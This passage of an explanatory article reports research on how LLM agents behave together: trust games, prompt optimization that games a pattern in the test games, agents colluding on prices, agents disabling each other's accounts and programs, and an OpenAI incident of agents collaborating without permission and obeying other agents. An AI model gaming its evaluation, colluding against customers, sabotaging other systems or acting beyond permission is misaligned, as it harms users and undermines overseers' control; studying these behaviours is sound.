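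OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol investigated 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. It kept investigating well past the fee at which doing so was no longer in its private interest, and mostly stopped at roughly the fee where the pair no longer gained. With scripted partners, it had followed its private payoff almost exactly. In that test it was explicitly told its own share of the team reward, which may explain the difference.

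Claude Fable 5 changed in the opposite direction. With scripted partners, it nearly always helped, even at a loss. With a free partner, it investigated only 55.6% of the time when there was no fee and 5.6% at a fee of 0.15. Fear could explain this, since a scripted partner was certain to do its part and a free one was not. But at the standard fee of 0.10, only about half of Fable's play followed the required format, so its choices are harder to interpret than Sol's.

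None of these agents had learned the game by playing it together. Malenfant trained the weights of some smaller models, but the reinforcement learning mainly rewarded an agent for matching the action in a prepared script. For SmolLM3-3B, imitating scripted games raised the team's success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%, while this kind of reinforcement learning on its own barely changed the rate.

Another method, GEPA, rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score in the game, without changing its weights. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but investigations, which were how the agents helped each other, fell from 51% to almost none. The new instructions were to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and choose the next one, which worked because Malenfant had generated the games with that pattern. When he removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed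 it, success fell to zero.

To fix this, Malenfant wrote versions of each game that looked identical to the agents but had different unsafe options, and gave credit for investigating only when it improved the result in every version. With instructions chosen this way, Muse always investigated and the team always succeeded, whichever pattern the games followed.

### Claude agents that had not trained together

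Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company gave groups of Claude agents shared tasks. The agents received instructions and, in many tasks, a way to communicate. Anthropic reports no joint training, so the experiments show how existing models behave together rather than what they learn from one another.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations, whether or not it is a good one. When agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and could not coordinate, they flooded it. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

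The agents cooperated much more easily when they set prices. Between three and eight of them sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Even without any messaging, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This cooperation helped the sellers but would have meant higher prices for their customers.

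Agents helped each other less reliably with information. In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these pointed to the right option when pooled. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents had no reason to withhold anything, so selfishness is a poor explanation for the failures.

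Anthropic also gave agents conflicting goals. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were hindering them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs and disabled each other's accounts. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

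These agents obstructed one another without any training in a contest, because each was pursuing an instruction that only one of them could carry out. The agents that stopped fighting did so after working out that the others had conflicting orders, and many then asked a human to decide.

### Could group reward teach agents to sacrifice their own score?

During a 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents worked together without permission, and some gave up their own scores to get information that might help the others. Neither greed nor ordinary cheating can explain this, because an agent that cheats on a test does so to raise its own score.

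A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, hypothesizes that OpenAI had trained the model in groups whose members each received the sum of the group's scores. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem. One of them abandons its own attempt to test an idea for the other four, which raises their chances to 40% each. Its own expected score falls from 0.2 to 0, but the group's rises from 1 to 1.6. Training on the sum would reinforce this sacrifice, whereas training on individual scores would discourage it. The agent might then continue to make such sacrifices in an evaluation where agents don't share scores.

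The post compares this with kin selection in biology, where a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if the sacrifice saves enough relatives that carry the same gene. Copies of a model are closer than any relatives, because an update to the shared weights changes them all.

The evidence is indirect. The post quotes OpenAI as confirming that it trains systems of several communicating agents and attributing some unplanned collaboration during training to that experience. OpenAI had used team rewards before, for its hide-and-seek agents and for a team that played the video game Dota 2. None of this shows how OpenAI rewarded the model in the incident. The post also cites the poor coordination of Anthropic's agents as support for its argument, but those were different models doing different tasks.

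Trust-and-Split offers some support from a controlled experiment. Agents trained on the summed reward kept giving coins to greedy partners, though they would have earned 10 more points per round by being greedy too. Training on summed rewards can therefore make a language model generous even to partners who do not reciprocate. But the agents were still playing the game they had trained on, so the experiment does not show whether the habit would carry over to a new task.

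A commenter on the post suggests another explanation, which doesn't require a group reward. Developers often have one agent direct several others, and some published methods reward the subordinate agents according to the director's result. A subordinate agent may then do best by following whatever instructions it finds in its surroundings, without working out how they serve the overall goal. The commenter compares this to ants following trails left by other ants. An agent trained this way could give up its score because another agent told it to, without having any goal of helping the group. The commenter doesn't know whether OpenAI trains its agents this way, and says the explanation fails if it doesn't.

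If group reward is responsible, an agent should sacrifice more when it expects the group to gain more. If the agent has a habit of following instructions, its sacrifices should depend on what other agents ask for, even when the group gains little. The commenter found examples of both patterns in the published account of the incident. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the group's benefit and the instructions independently, using models whose training rewards the researchers had set themselves.
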